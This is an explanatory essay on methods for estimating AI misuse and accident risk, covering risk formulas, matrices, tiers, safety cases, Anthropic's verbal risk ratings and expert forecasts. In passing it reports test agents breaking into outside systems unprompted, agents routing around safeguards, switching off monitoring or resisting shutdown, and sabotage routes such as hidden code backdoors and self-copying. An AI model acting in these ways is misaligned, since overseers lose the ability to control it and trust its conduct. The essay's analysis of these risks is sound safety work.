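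They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans, because there is a 28% chance that both would fail and no attack takes place. Testing does reduce the number of attacks, but not the harm. Without testing, the attacker always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. With testing, the attacker succeeds 72% of the time, so the expected harm without any defence rises by a fifth. Anyone who counted only attempts would report an improvement. This mistake would be easy to make with AI, because a model that lets criminals rehearse an attack on a copy of the target's network could reduce failed attempts and increase successful ones.

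Publishing a risk estimate can also change the risk. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who makes a published ranking wrong by avoiding the plans that defenders ranked as most likely, expecting to find them well defended.

### Whether the formula still helps with ranking

Supporters of the formula make a modest claim for it. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) call expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk, as quoted by Brown and Cox. An agency with thousands of possible targets needs a first ranking, and even a rough calculation will place a chemical plant in a city above a remote warehouse. The National Research Council also supports threat, vulnerability and consequence as headings for thinking about risk, but rejects their product as an estimate.

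In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox dispute even the ranking, because correlations that the formula leaves out can reverse it, as happened with the two hospitals. Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider facts that only the terrorists know.

The ranking defence works when the differences are large, because a hundredfold gap in possible deaths will outweigh most errors in the other factors. It does not apply to choosing safeguards, because a safeguard changes the threat the analyst has just estimated.

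Officials have sometimes not tried to estimate the difficult factors at all. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant for its security grants, partly because it lacked the staff to assess each one. In most programmes, it gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence a weight of 80%. Population largely determined the consequence score, so FEMA was in effect using population as a proxy for risk, and the Council advised it to say so explicitly.

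### Attacker tiers and games

A simple improvement is to divide attackers by skill and resources, as Murray and colleagues did with their five levels. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each have a 0.1% chance of success and ten experts each have a 20% chance, for three expected successes a year. A filter that stops 95% of the amateurs and 10% of the experts blocks 94% of all attempts but reduces expected successes by only 38%, from 3 to 1.85. A developer that reported the 94% figure would greatly overstate the protection.

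Companies disagree about which attackers to consider. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that Amazon's cyber threshold refers to moderately skilled attackers, Meta's and Google DeepMind's refer to highly skilled ones, and Microsoft's refers to people at both ends of the skill range. It isn't safe to leave out any skill level, because AI did not consistently help either amateurs or experts more in the nine cyber scenarios of Murray and colleagues.

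Tiers describe what attackers can do but not what they will choose to do. To account for those choices, Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the attacker worst off.

Suppose the developer with two routes to protect can reduce the attacker's chances of success by a total of 20 percentage points. If it removes all 20 points from the first route, the chances become 10% and 20%, and the attacker takes the second route. If it removes 15 points from the first and 5 from the second, both chances are 15%, and the attacker gains nothing by switching. The even-split calculation gives 15% for both plans, so it can't be used to choose between them.

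Such models are practical for physical networks. By 2010, students at the Naval Postgraduate School had completed more than 100 studies of power grids, railways and other infrastructure networks, some of them with attacker-defender models. These models are harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because nobody can list every way to misuse it as they can list the lines in a power grid. The results also depend on the attacker's aims, since a gang that wants money and a state that wants secrets will respond differently to the same safeguard.

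### Bayesian networks and FAIR

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows that show which ones influence which. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using these networks, which can include defences as nodes, instead of thresholds that treat a model as dangerous above a certain score and safe below it.

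In a small example of a causal network, the success of a break-in depends on whether the AI model can write working attack code and whether the target has fixed a known flaw.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Flaw not fixed | Flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model can write the code | 60% | 10% |
| Model cannot | 20% | 5% |

If the two causes are independent and each has a 50% probability, the overall chance of success is about 24%. If a test shows that the model can write the code, the chance rises to 35%. If defenders then fix the flaw at 90% of targets, it drops to 15%. A regulator could require action when the chance of success exceeds a chosen level, such as 20%, and the decision would change with new evidence about the model or the defences.

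The 15% holds only if attackers keep exploiting the same flaw. They may respond to the repairs by using stolen passwords instead, and defenders will respond to that. A standard Bayesian network cannot represent this loop, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started. Jackson and colleagues mention one way around this, using separate nodes for each period so that January's attacks influence February's defences, but every added period means more probabilities to estimate. A node's probability table also grows quickly with the number of causes, and a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

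Experts have to supply many of these numbers. One technique treats an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations. If an expert puts the chance of success at 30% and the analyst gives that estimate the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 6 successes in 20. Six successes in ten real attempts would then raise the estimate to 12 in 30, or 40%. The weight depends on how confident the expert feels, which is an unreliable guide. Experts in the ransomware study often reported no extra uncertainty when their estimates were far from everyone else's.

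Companies can estimate their own cyber losses with a simpler method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). It divides risk into how often attackers act against a company, how likely they are to succeed and how much each success costs. Analysts give each factor a range and combine the ranges by simulation. FAIR suits a firm that regularly faces similar attacks and wants to know how much insurance to buy.

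Jackson and colleagues object that FAIR and similar frameworks assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable, and cannot represent abilities that change quickly. FAIR also measures risk from the viewpoint of one organisation. If a company spends $1 million on security and avoids $2 million in losses, the spending is worthwhile for that company even if the attackers rob another company instead. But a regulator has to count both companies' losses, and the spending may not have reduced the total.

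### Gross and net harm

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, for example to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Gross harm is the harm attackers add by using a model. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm defenders prevent by using the model. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimated for open access to Mythos Preview is a gross figure, because they assumed defenders gain nothing.

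Suppose yearly losses from cyber attacks depend on who has Heron 2.

| Who has Heron 2 | Yearly losses |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 million |
| Attackers only | $130 million |
| Defenders only | $60 million |
| Both | $90 million |

The gross harm of an open release is $30 million and defenders prevent $40 million, so the net harm is −$10 million. This negative figure shows only that an open release is better than no release. Releasing the model only to vetted defenders would reduce losses by $40 million, four times as much as an open release. That advantage would shrink if the vetting programme shut out small clinics that need the model, or if attackers obtained it anyway.

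Net harm also depends on timing. Attackers can use a new flaw on the day they find it, while a hospital may need months to update its equipment, so a model can do net harm in its first year and net good later. This is a reason to give defenders access first.

Netting can also hide a worse tail. If defenders use a model to prevent $40 million of routine fraud a year, and the same model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion attack on a power grid, the net expected harm is −$30 million a year. The chance of a disaster has still gone up, so the developer should report the harm prevented and the harm added separately, each with its own tail.

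### Harm with no human attacker

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm. In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing entered the computer systems of real organisations, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations.

Two of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' risk model, the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, cannot be given a value when there is no human attacker. An analyst who entered zero for them would get an expected harm of zero for an incident that had already happened. The attacker's skill tier and motive cannot be given a value either. The other two factors, the probability that an intrusion succeeds and the damage it does, still apply.

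Exposure factors fail in the same way. Anterola and colleagues set exposure at about zero when only the developer's staff can use a model. That is reasonable for criminals but wrong for an agent that breaks out of a test, and checking customers' identities doesn't reduce that risk.

To cover intrusions that AI agents begin without being asked, an analyst could replace the attackers and their attempts with the number of agent runs and the chance that a run begins such an intrusion. With 200,000 runs a year and a chance of 1 in 40,000, the analyst would expect five attempts a year. If one in five attempts succeeded and each success did $2 million of damage, the expected harm would be $2 million a year. The unit of exposure is then a run, whether in testing or commercial use.

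Unlike ordinary equipment, though, an agent may try another way in when a safeguard blocks the first. It then resembles the attacker with two routes, and an analyst who assumed a fixed split between routes would again misjudge the safeguard. But analysts cannot rely on the prospect of arrest to deter an agent. Some cases will also be hard to classify, such as when a user sets a legitimate goal and the agent breaks into a company to reach it. A developer that estimates misuse and accidents separately has to decide in advance where such a case belongs, or it may count the harm twice or not at all.

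## Risk matrices, tiers and verbal ratings

Nobody has good figures for many of the quantities in a risk model, such as how often an AI agent will start an intrusion on its own, so developers and regulators often grade risks instead of calculating them. A common tool is the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity categories with coloured cells, typically green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to monitor or reduce, and red for unacceptable ones.

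*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the popularity of risk matrices to their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and their reputation as the best choice when data are scarce. Organisations use them to assess risks in areas such as terrorism, highway construction and climate change. But little research has tested whether they improve decisions, as Cox pointed out in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

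### How a matrix can reverse two risks

Suppose an analyst rates likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. Risks below 0.5 on both scales are rated low, risks above 0.5 on both are rated high, and the rest are rated medium.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 | Low |
| Forged invoices | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Medium |

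The ransomware risk is 47 times larger but gets the lower grade, so a manager who starts with the highest grades will deal with forged invoices first.

Cox worked out three conditions a matrix must meet to avoid the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises them. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as possible, and a small change in likelihood or severity should never turn a green risk red. On a three-by-three grid with equal categories, only one colouring meets all three conditions.

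| | Likelihood below 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | Above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity above 2/3 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Severity below 1/3 | Green | Green | Green |

Rare disasters belong in the top left cell, where likelihood is low and severity is high. This cell can't be red because it includes risks with a likelihood of almost zero, whose product of likelihood and severity is smaller than that of many green risks. As a result, a 33% chance of the worst outcome on the scale (product 0.33) is green, while a risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.34 each (product 0.12) is yellow. Such a grid is a bad choice for AI catastrophes because nearly all of them are rare and severe.

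Matrices do even worse when the more harmful events are also the less likely ones, as in Heron's three scenarios. If the likelihood and severity of each risk in the two-by-two grid add up to 0.75, a risk with both at 0.375 has a product of 0.14 and is graded low, while a risk at 0.6 and 0.15 has a product of 0.09 and is graded medium. Every medium risk here has a product below 0.125 and every low risk has one above it, so the matrix puts the two groups in the wrong order. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such cases, because a random ranking would be better. Eight to Late adds that such cases are quite common.

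Grades are also a poor guide to spending on safeguards. For an event with a severity of 0.9, lowering the likelihood from 0.99 to 0.51 reduces the product of severity and likelihood by 0.43 but leaves the grade at high. Lowering the likelihood from 0.51 to 0.49 reduces the product by only 0.018, yet it lowers the grade to medium.

The analyst must also choose one severity category for an event whose severity is uncertain. Suppose an escaped AI agent would kill one person in 99 cases out of 100 and 10,000 people in the remaining case. The typical death toll is 1, the mean is about 101 and the worst case is 10,000, so the analyst could defend placing the event in any of three rows of the matrix.

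Many matrices fail conditions they could meet. A review of oil-industry papers, described in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, found that most contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells representing less risk than yellow ones. Many practitioners copied the category ranges from company documents because there is no scientific method for choosing them.

Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices keep workshop participants on track and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, though he concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. But a workshop can have the same discussion over a chart of likelihood and severity without coloured cells. Wolters Kluwer suggests that people stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and spend the time mapping possible accidents and checking the controls that prevent them.

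### Tenfold bands

Some of these faults come from dividing the scales into equal steps. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, instead propose coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for both likelihood and severity. Assessors who can't justify a precise probability for a new or rare event may still be able to justify a band. The paper adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to trace how a plant could fail and estimate the probability of each sequence of events.

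Assessors first look for hazards in each aspect of the AI system, such as its abilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace the path from each hazard to harm in society, choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card with an overall estimate.

The next table applies tenfold bands to Heron's three scenarios.

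| Scenario | Yearly likelihood | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Chemical attack | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Pathogen | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 million to 10 million | 1 to 100 |

The pathogen ranks first, as it does in the exact calculation, although it is by far the least likely. Tenfold bands also limit the size of ranking errors. If one risk's range starts 100 times higher than another's, as the pathogen's does compared with the hospital's, the order must be right. If it starts only ten times higher, the order may be wrong, but the lower-ranked risk is at most ten times larger than the one above it.

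The drawback is that each range covers a factor of 100. But assessors can add up bands, which they can't do with ratings such as "very low". For example, twenty independent scenarios, each with a yearly likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, have a total yearly likelihood between about 0.2% and 2%.

### Tiers with a fixed response

A grade has more effect if someone has decided in advance what must happen when a system receives it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened to discuss a common standard for risk tiers. It defines these as categories based on expected harm, each with its own safeguards. The tiers might be "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and a developer that couldn't reduce a system's risk to an acceptable level would not release it.

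In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one are acceptable, but a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second are not. If the tiers follow expected harm, a serious harm counts for between 17 and 95 times as much as an insignificant one (0.85 / 0.05 and 0.95 / 0.01). A developer that publishes numerical tiers therefore reveals something about how it weighs different harms, and the public can dispute that weighting.

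Caputo and colleagues consider cyber attacks the best candidate for numerical tiers. Existing records provide a baseline, and small harms will probably appear before large ones because AI systems will break into weakly defended networks first. Loss of control is harder to put into numbers because its possible outcomes vary widely in severity. Where numerical tiers are impractical, they would base the tiers on scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. For loss of control, the lowest tier might be an agent that switches off its monitoring during a test, and the top tier an agent that its operators can't shut down. This works only if harm arrives in stages, with enough time between them to respond.

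The European Union's Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, also uses tiers. It asks developers to define measurable capability tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers may add risk estimates to the definition, or use other acceptance criteria where tiers don't suit the risk. They must also explain how the criteria show that a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin.

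These tiers are closer to capability thresholds than to the expected-harm tiers of Caputo and colleagues. The Code also lets developers express risk estimates as words, matrices or numbers, so one developer may report a probability and another "moderate" for the same threat. A regulator can check that each developer followed its own criteria but can't add up or compare the results. The Code largely leaves developers to propose how much risk is acceptable, which Caputo and colleagues regard as a political question.

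### Red lines

A red line forbids an outcome however unlikely it is. Taken literally, it would rule out every powerful model, because each has some chance of contributing to a disaster, even if only 1 in a trillion. It would also treat a model with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster the same as one with a 1 in a billion chance.

Red lines work better when they forbid conduct, because a company can obey a ban on offering a particular service without estimating any probability, and an inspector can check that it has complied. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for example, sorted AI systems into four categories and banned the practices in the most dangerous one (Budish, 2021, *AI’s Risky Business*).

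Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors all combine absolute requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. In physical engineering, such requirements rely on designs that engineers can verify. Developers can't yet verify AI models in this way, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe systems. Until that research succeeds, a developer can't promise that none of its models will ever help cause an epidemic, though it can promise never to connect an untested model to a laboratory.

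### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each.

The analysis of sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has this form. Sabotage here means an AI model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argued that earlier models and its training methods gave little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6, and that its tests found none. It also argued that the model could not have undermined those tests and had limited ability to reason in secret. It then described its safeguards and examined eight routes to harm, such as a model hiding a backdoor in code or copying itself to outside computers.

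According to Touzet and colleagues, a safety case does not aim to estimate likelihood and severity, so it can't replace a risk model, though it can draw on one. Its main claim may still contain a number, such as a yearly chance of disaster below one in a million. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that anyone who uses such a number must also allow for errors in the argument behind it:

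$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

Suppose the argument supports a risk of one in a million, but has a 1% chance of a serious flaw that would make the risk one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible flaw. An independent review of the argument would therefore be worth more than further evidence to support a claim of one in ten million.

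Outsiders can check the argument behind a verbal rating if the developer publishes it with the rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined another part of the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR, which also saw some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating and criticised the rigour of the analysis. That doesn't show that the risk was higher.

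### Anthropic's ratings from February to August 2026

Anthropic's ratings of the danger from its models' own misbehaviour changed several times in 2026.

| Date and document | Rating |
|---|---|
| February, Risk Report | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April, update for Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| July, system card for Claude Opus 5 | "Very low" |
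| August, Risk Report | "Low" |

The February summary attaches no probability to these words. Anthropic gave a figure for severity by focusing on sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely, but this is a relative increase over a baseline it did not state. For likelihood, it described two situations. It would consider such an impact "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did, and "highly plausible" if models did major technical work with very little oversight. These descriptions explain what the rating depends on, but not how large the risk is.

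The words don't even form a clear order. Anthropic said in April that the risk had risen. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 dropped the qualification and rated the risk "very low", which sounds lower than the February rating. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had fallen back.

The August change is also ambiguous. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic had seen models take actions that conflicted with their intended behaviour to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose "low" because of uncertainty, partly after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. This caution is reasonable, but it means the rating rose largely because Anthropic had become less sure. Someone who saw only the new word might conclude that the estimated risk had gone up tenfold.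 In February, Anthropic avoided this problem for novel chemical and biological weapons by rating the risk "low" and adding that the uncertainty was substantial.

The summary table in Anthropic's February report gave each threat only one rating, although the report was meant to assess both marginal and absolute risk. Similar ratings may also rest on different amounts of analysis. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the August report sets out a more formal model for misalignment than for automated research or weapons.

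The ratings are a small part of what Anthropic published. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them for information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. Most of that value is in the 186 pages of the August report and would remain if Anthropic replaced its verbal ratings with numerical ranges.

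### What people understand by "unlikely"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65%, while an official who read the estimate had assumed they were much lower. When Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

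Publishing a table of definitions doesn't fully solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked volunteers to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Even those who could consult the definitions tended to give answers too close to 50%, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the IPCC intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

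Verbal ratings can cause much larger misunderstandings when the risks are catastrophic. Kent's colleagues differed by a factor of four, but one reader might take "very low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance per year and another 1 in 1,000,000. If the event would kill a million people, the first reader would expect an average of 10,000 deaths a year and the second would expect one.

### The defence of words

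Budish argues that AI governance should favour qualitative descriptions of risk because numbers give a false sense of certainty, many harms are hard to quantify, and the people affected should assess risks alongside experts.

A single figure such as 0.0013% can give a false sense of certainty. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers, but they also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. A developer can instead report a range, such as 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, which shows both its estimate and how uncertain it is, while the word "low" shows neither.

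Budish's argument is stronger for harms that have no natural unit. He cites a trade dispute in which the United States challenged a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. A World Trade Organization panel held that a risk assessment must be purely scientific. The appeal body also found fault with the ban, but it ruled that an assessment may include factors that laboratory methods can't quantify. A metric based on deaths and dollars would miss the serious harm done by an AI-driven campaign that destroyed trust in elections, if nobody died or lost money.

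However, a harm with no unit of measurement can still have a probability. An analyst could estimate a 1% to 5% chance that forged videos lead a court to annul a national election, and describe the damage in words. The argument is also weaker for cyber and biological attacks, whose harm is easier to measure in deaths and money.

Budish points out that some parts of a risk assessment are political, such as whether American estimates of climate damage should count harm to foreigners. The public has a good claim to a say in these choices, which experts can easily hide inside a number. But vague words don't help people decide how much risk to accept. Two neighbours of a laboratory who both accept a "low" risk may have very different probabilities in mind. They could take part more effectively by helping to choose which harms to count and what limit to set, and then comparing that limit with a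 numerical range for the risk.

### Giving the words numbers

A developer can keep verbal ratings and define them. The IPCC's scale is too coarse for this purpose, because its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability below 1%. Heron's developer might use the following scale instead.

| Rating | Yearly chance that Heron causes at least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Very low | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
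| Low | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Moderate | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| High | Above 1 in 100 |

The developer should print the range beside the word each time and report its confidence separately. For example, it could write, "Our best estimate is very low (below 1 in 1,000,000), but we can't rule out low (up to 1 in 10,000)." If Anthropic had reported its ratings this way, readers in August could have seen whether its best estimate had risen or only the upper limit.

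A developer with no sound basis for choosing between estimates of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 can give a range that covers several ratings. If the evidence is compatible with everything from "very low" to "high", the accurate rating is "unknown", and a regulator should not treat the risk as "low".

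## Expert probabilities, incident counts and what they can support

Heron's developer needs a source for both ends of a range such as 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. It can count incidents (12 unauthorised intrusions in 4,000 agent runs is a frequency of 0.3% per run) or calculate a probability with a risk model. If it can do neither, it has to rely on subjective probability, the degree of belief that Kaplan and Garrick distinguished from frequency.

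Counting and calculation are enough to estimate the risk from asteroids, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Researchers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable count or theory for AI catastrophes.

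Risk models for AI therefore contain subjective probabilities, even when their results look like measurements. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an estimated 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The same rise in probability would add 850 expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 85,000 if it killed 10 million.

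### Four years without a catastrophe

In the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI caused no catastrophe. If catastrophes arrive at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

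Four years without a catastrophe puts the upper bound on the rate at about 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months on average, so the record rules out almost none of the rates that anyone believes. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

The record does little to settle disputes either. Suppose an optimist puts the rate at one in a million a year and a pessimist puts it at 10% a year. Four years without an event would be almost certain if the optimist is right and would have a 67% chance if the pessimist is right. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now put the chance that the optimist is right at 60%.

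If the rate doubled every year instead of staying constant, the same record would be compatible with 0.2 catastrophes in the first year and 3.2 in the fifth.

### Near misses and incident reports

Smaller events are more common than catastrophes, so analysts can count them. Suppose agents under test break into outside systems ten times a year, and one in 1,000 of these intrusions would lead to a catastrophe. The expected rate of catastrophes would then be 1% a year. If the share were one in 100,000, the expected rate would be 0.01%. The count of intrusions doesn't show which share is right, so the estimate still depends on what analysts believe.

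Near misses also reveal dangers that nobody had listed. Collman, Rogero and Brewer describe in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* how oil companies investigate incidents and near misses to find unknown risks and document them. Each documented risk has either a plan or a manager's explicit acceptance.

Counts of reported incidents are harder to interpret. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on news coverage, so they are likely to miss harms that companies do not disclose or that victims never trace to AI. The number of reports can rise because AI causes more harm, because more people use it or because journalists take more interest. A developer that searches its logs carefully will also report more incidents than a careless one. California's reporting duties took effect in January 2026, so the state's counts may rise even if nothing else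 changes.

Recorded losses from cyber crime can rise because victims report a larger share of them. The FBI recorded $10.3 billion in losses in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If victims had reported 5% of their losses in 2022 and 10% in 2025, total losses would hardly have changed.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let researchers count the harms of drugs. A laboratory test can identify liver damage, but there is no standard test for whether AI caused a fraud. Lists of possible harms can't replace counts of harms that have occurred. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries, so counting them doesn't even show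 how many distinct risks it contains.

### What forecasters have said

Because there is so little to count, researchers have asked people for their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then debated in groups, with experts and superforecasters kept separate. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so FRI rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

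For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), FRI later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics in 2028. It also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), most recently in May and June 2026, about catastrophes. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish AI research. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents.

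| Forecasters | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Same | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| 2025 biology study, experts | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000, per year | 0.3% |
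| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | Same | 10% |
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% |

Forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate and financial rewards for persuading others. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

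Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 1%. If 60% of the worried group and 10% of the others replied to a survey, the worried would outnumber the others 120 to 80, and the median would be 20% instead of 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of bias a serious limitation of the AI Impacts surveys. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method.

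### Wording, period and conditions

Changing the wording of a survey question can move the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports an even chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. The equivalent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, but 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. The general question already includes that cause, so its answer should be at least as high.

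Probabilities can seem to disagree because they cover different periods. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe under slow progress is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. The second figure is 25 times the first, but spread evenly over their periods, they come to about 0.02% and 0.03% a year.

Experts' estimates shift further when the question specifies conditions. In the 2025 biology study, the experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if models gained several stated abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. LEAP's experts raised their median estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 from 0.08% to 1% if progress were rapid. That is a twelvefold increase, compared with fivefold increases for 2050 and 2100. Such comparisons don't isolate the effect of speed, because a forecaster may imagine that a world with rapid progress also has fiercer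 competition and weaker regulation.

To turn conditional forecasts into an overall probability, an analyst needs the chance of each condition. FRI asked LEAP's expert panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. LEAP's first report described the answer, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that FRI corrected this wording after a critic objected. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario may think there is no chance that most of them will. An analyst who used 23% as the chance of rapid progress and 77% as the chance of slow progress would get a risk of 3.8% by 2100, but would be treating a forecast share of the panel as a probability.

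### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. By 2025, FRI could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, as it reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and the experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Across this and three other AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. These four surprises are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models.

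Both groups also overestimated some progress, expecting clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule predicting no change. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

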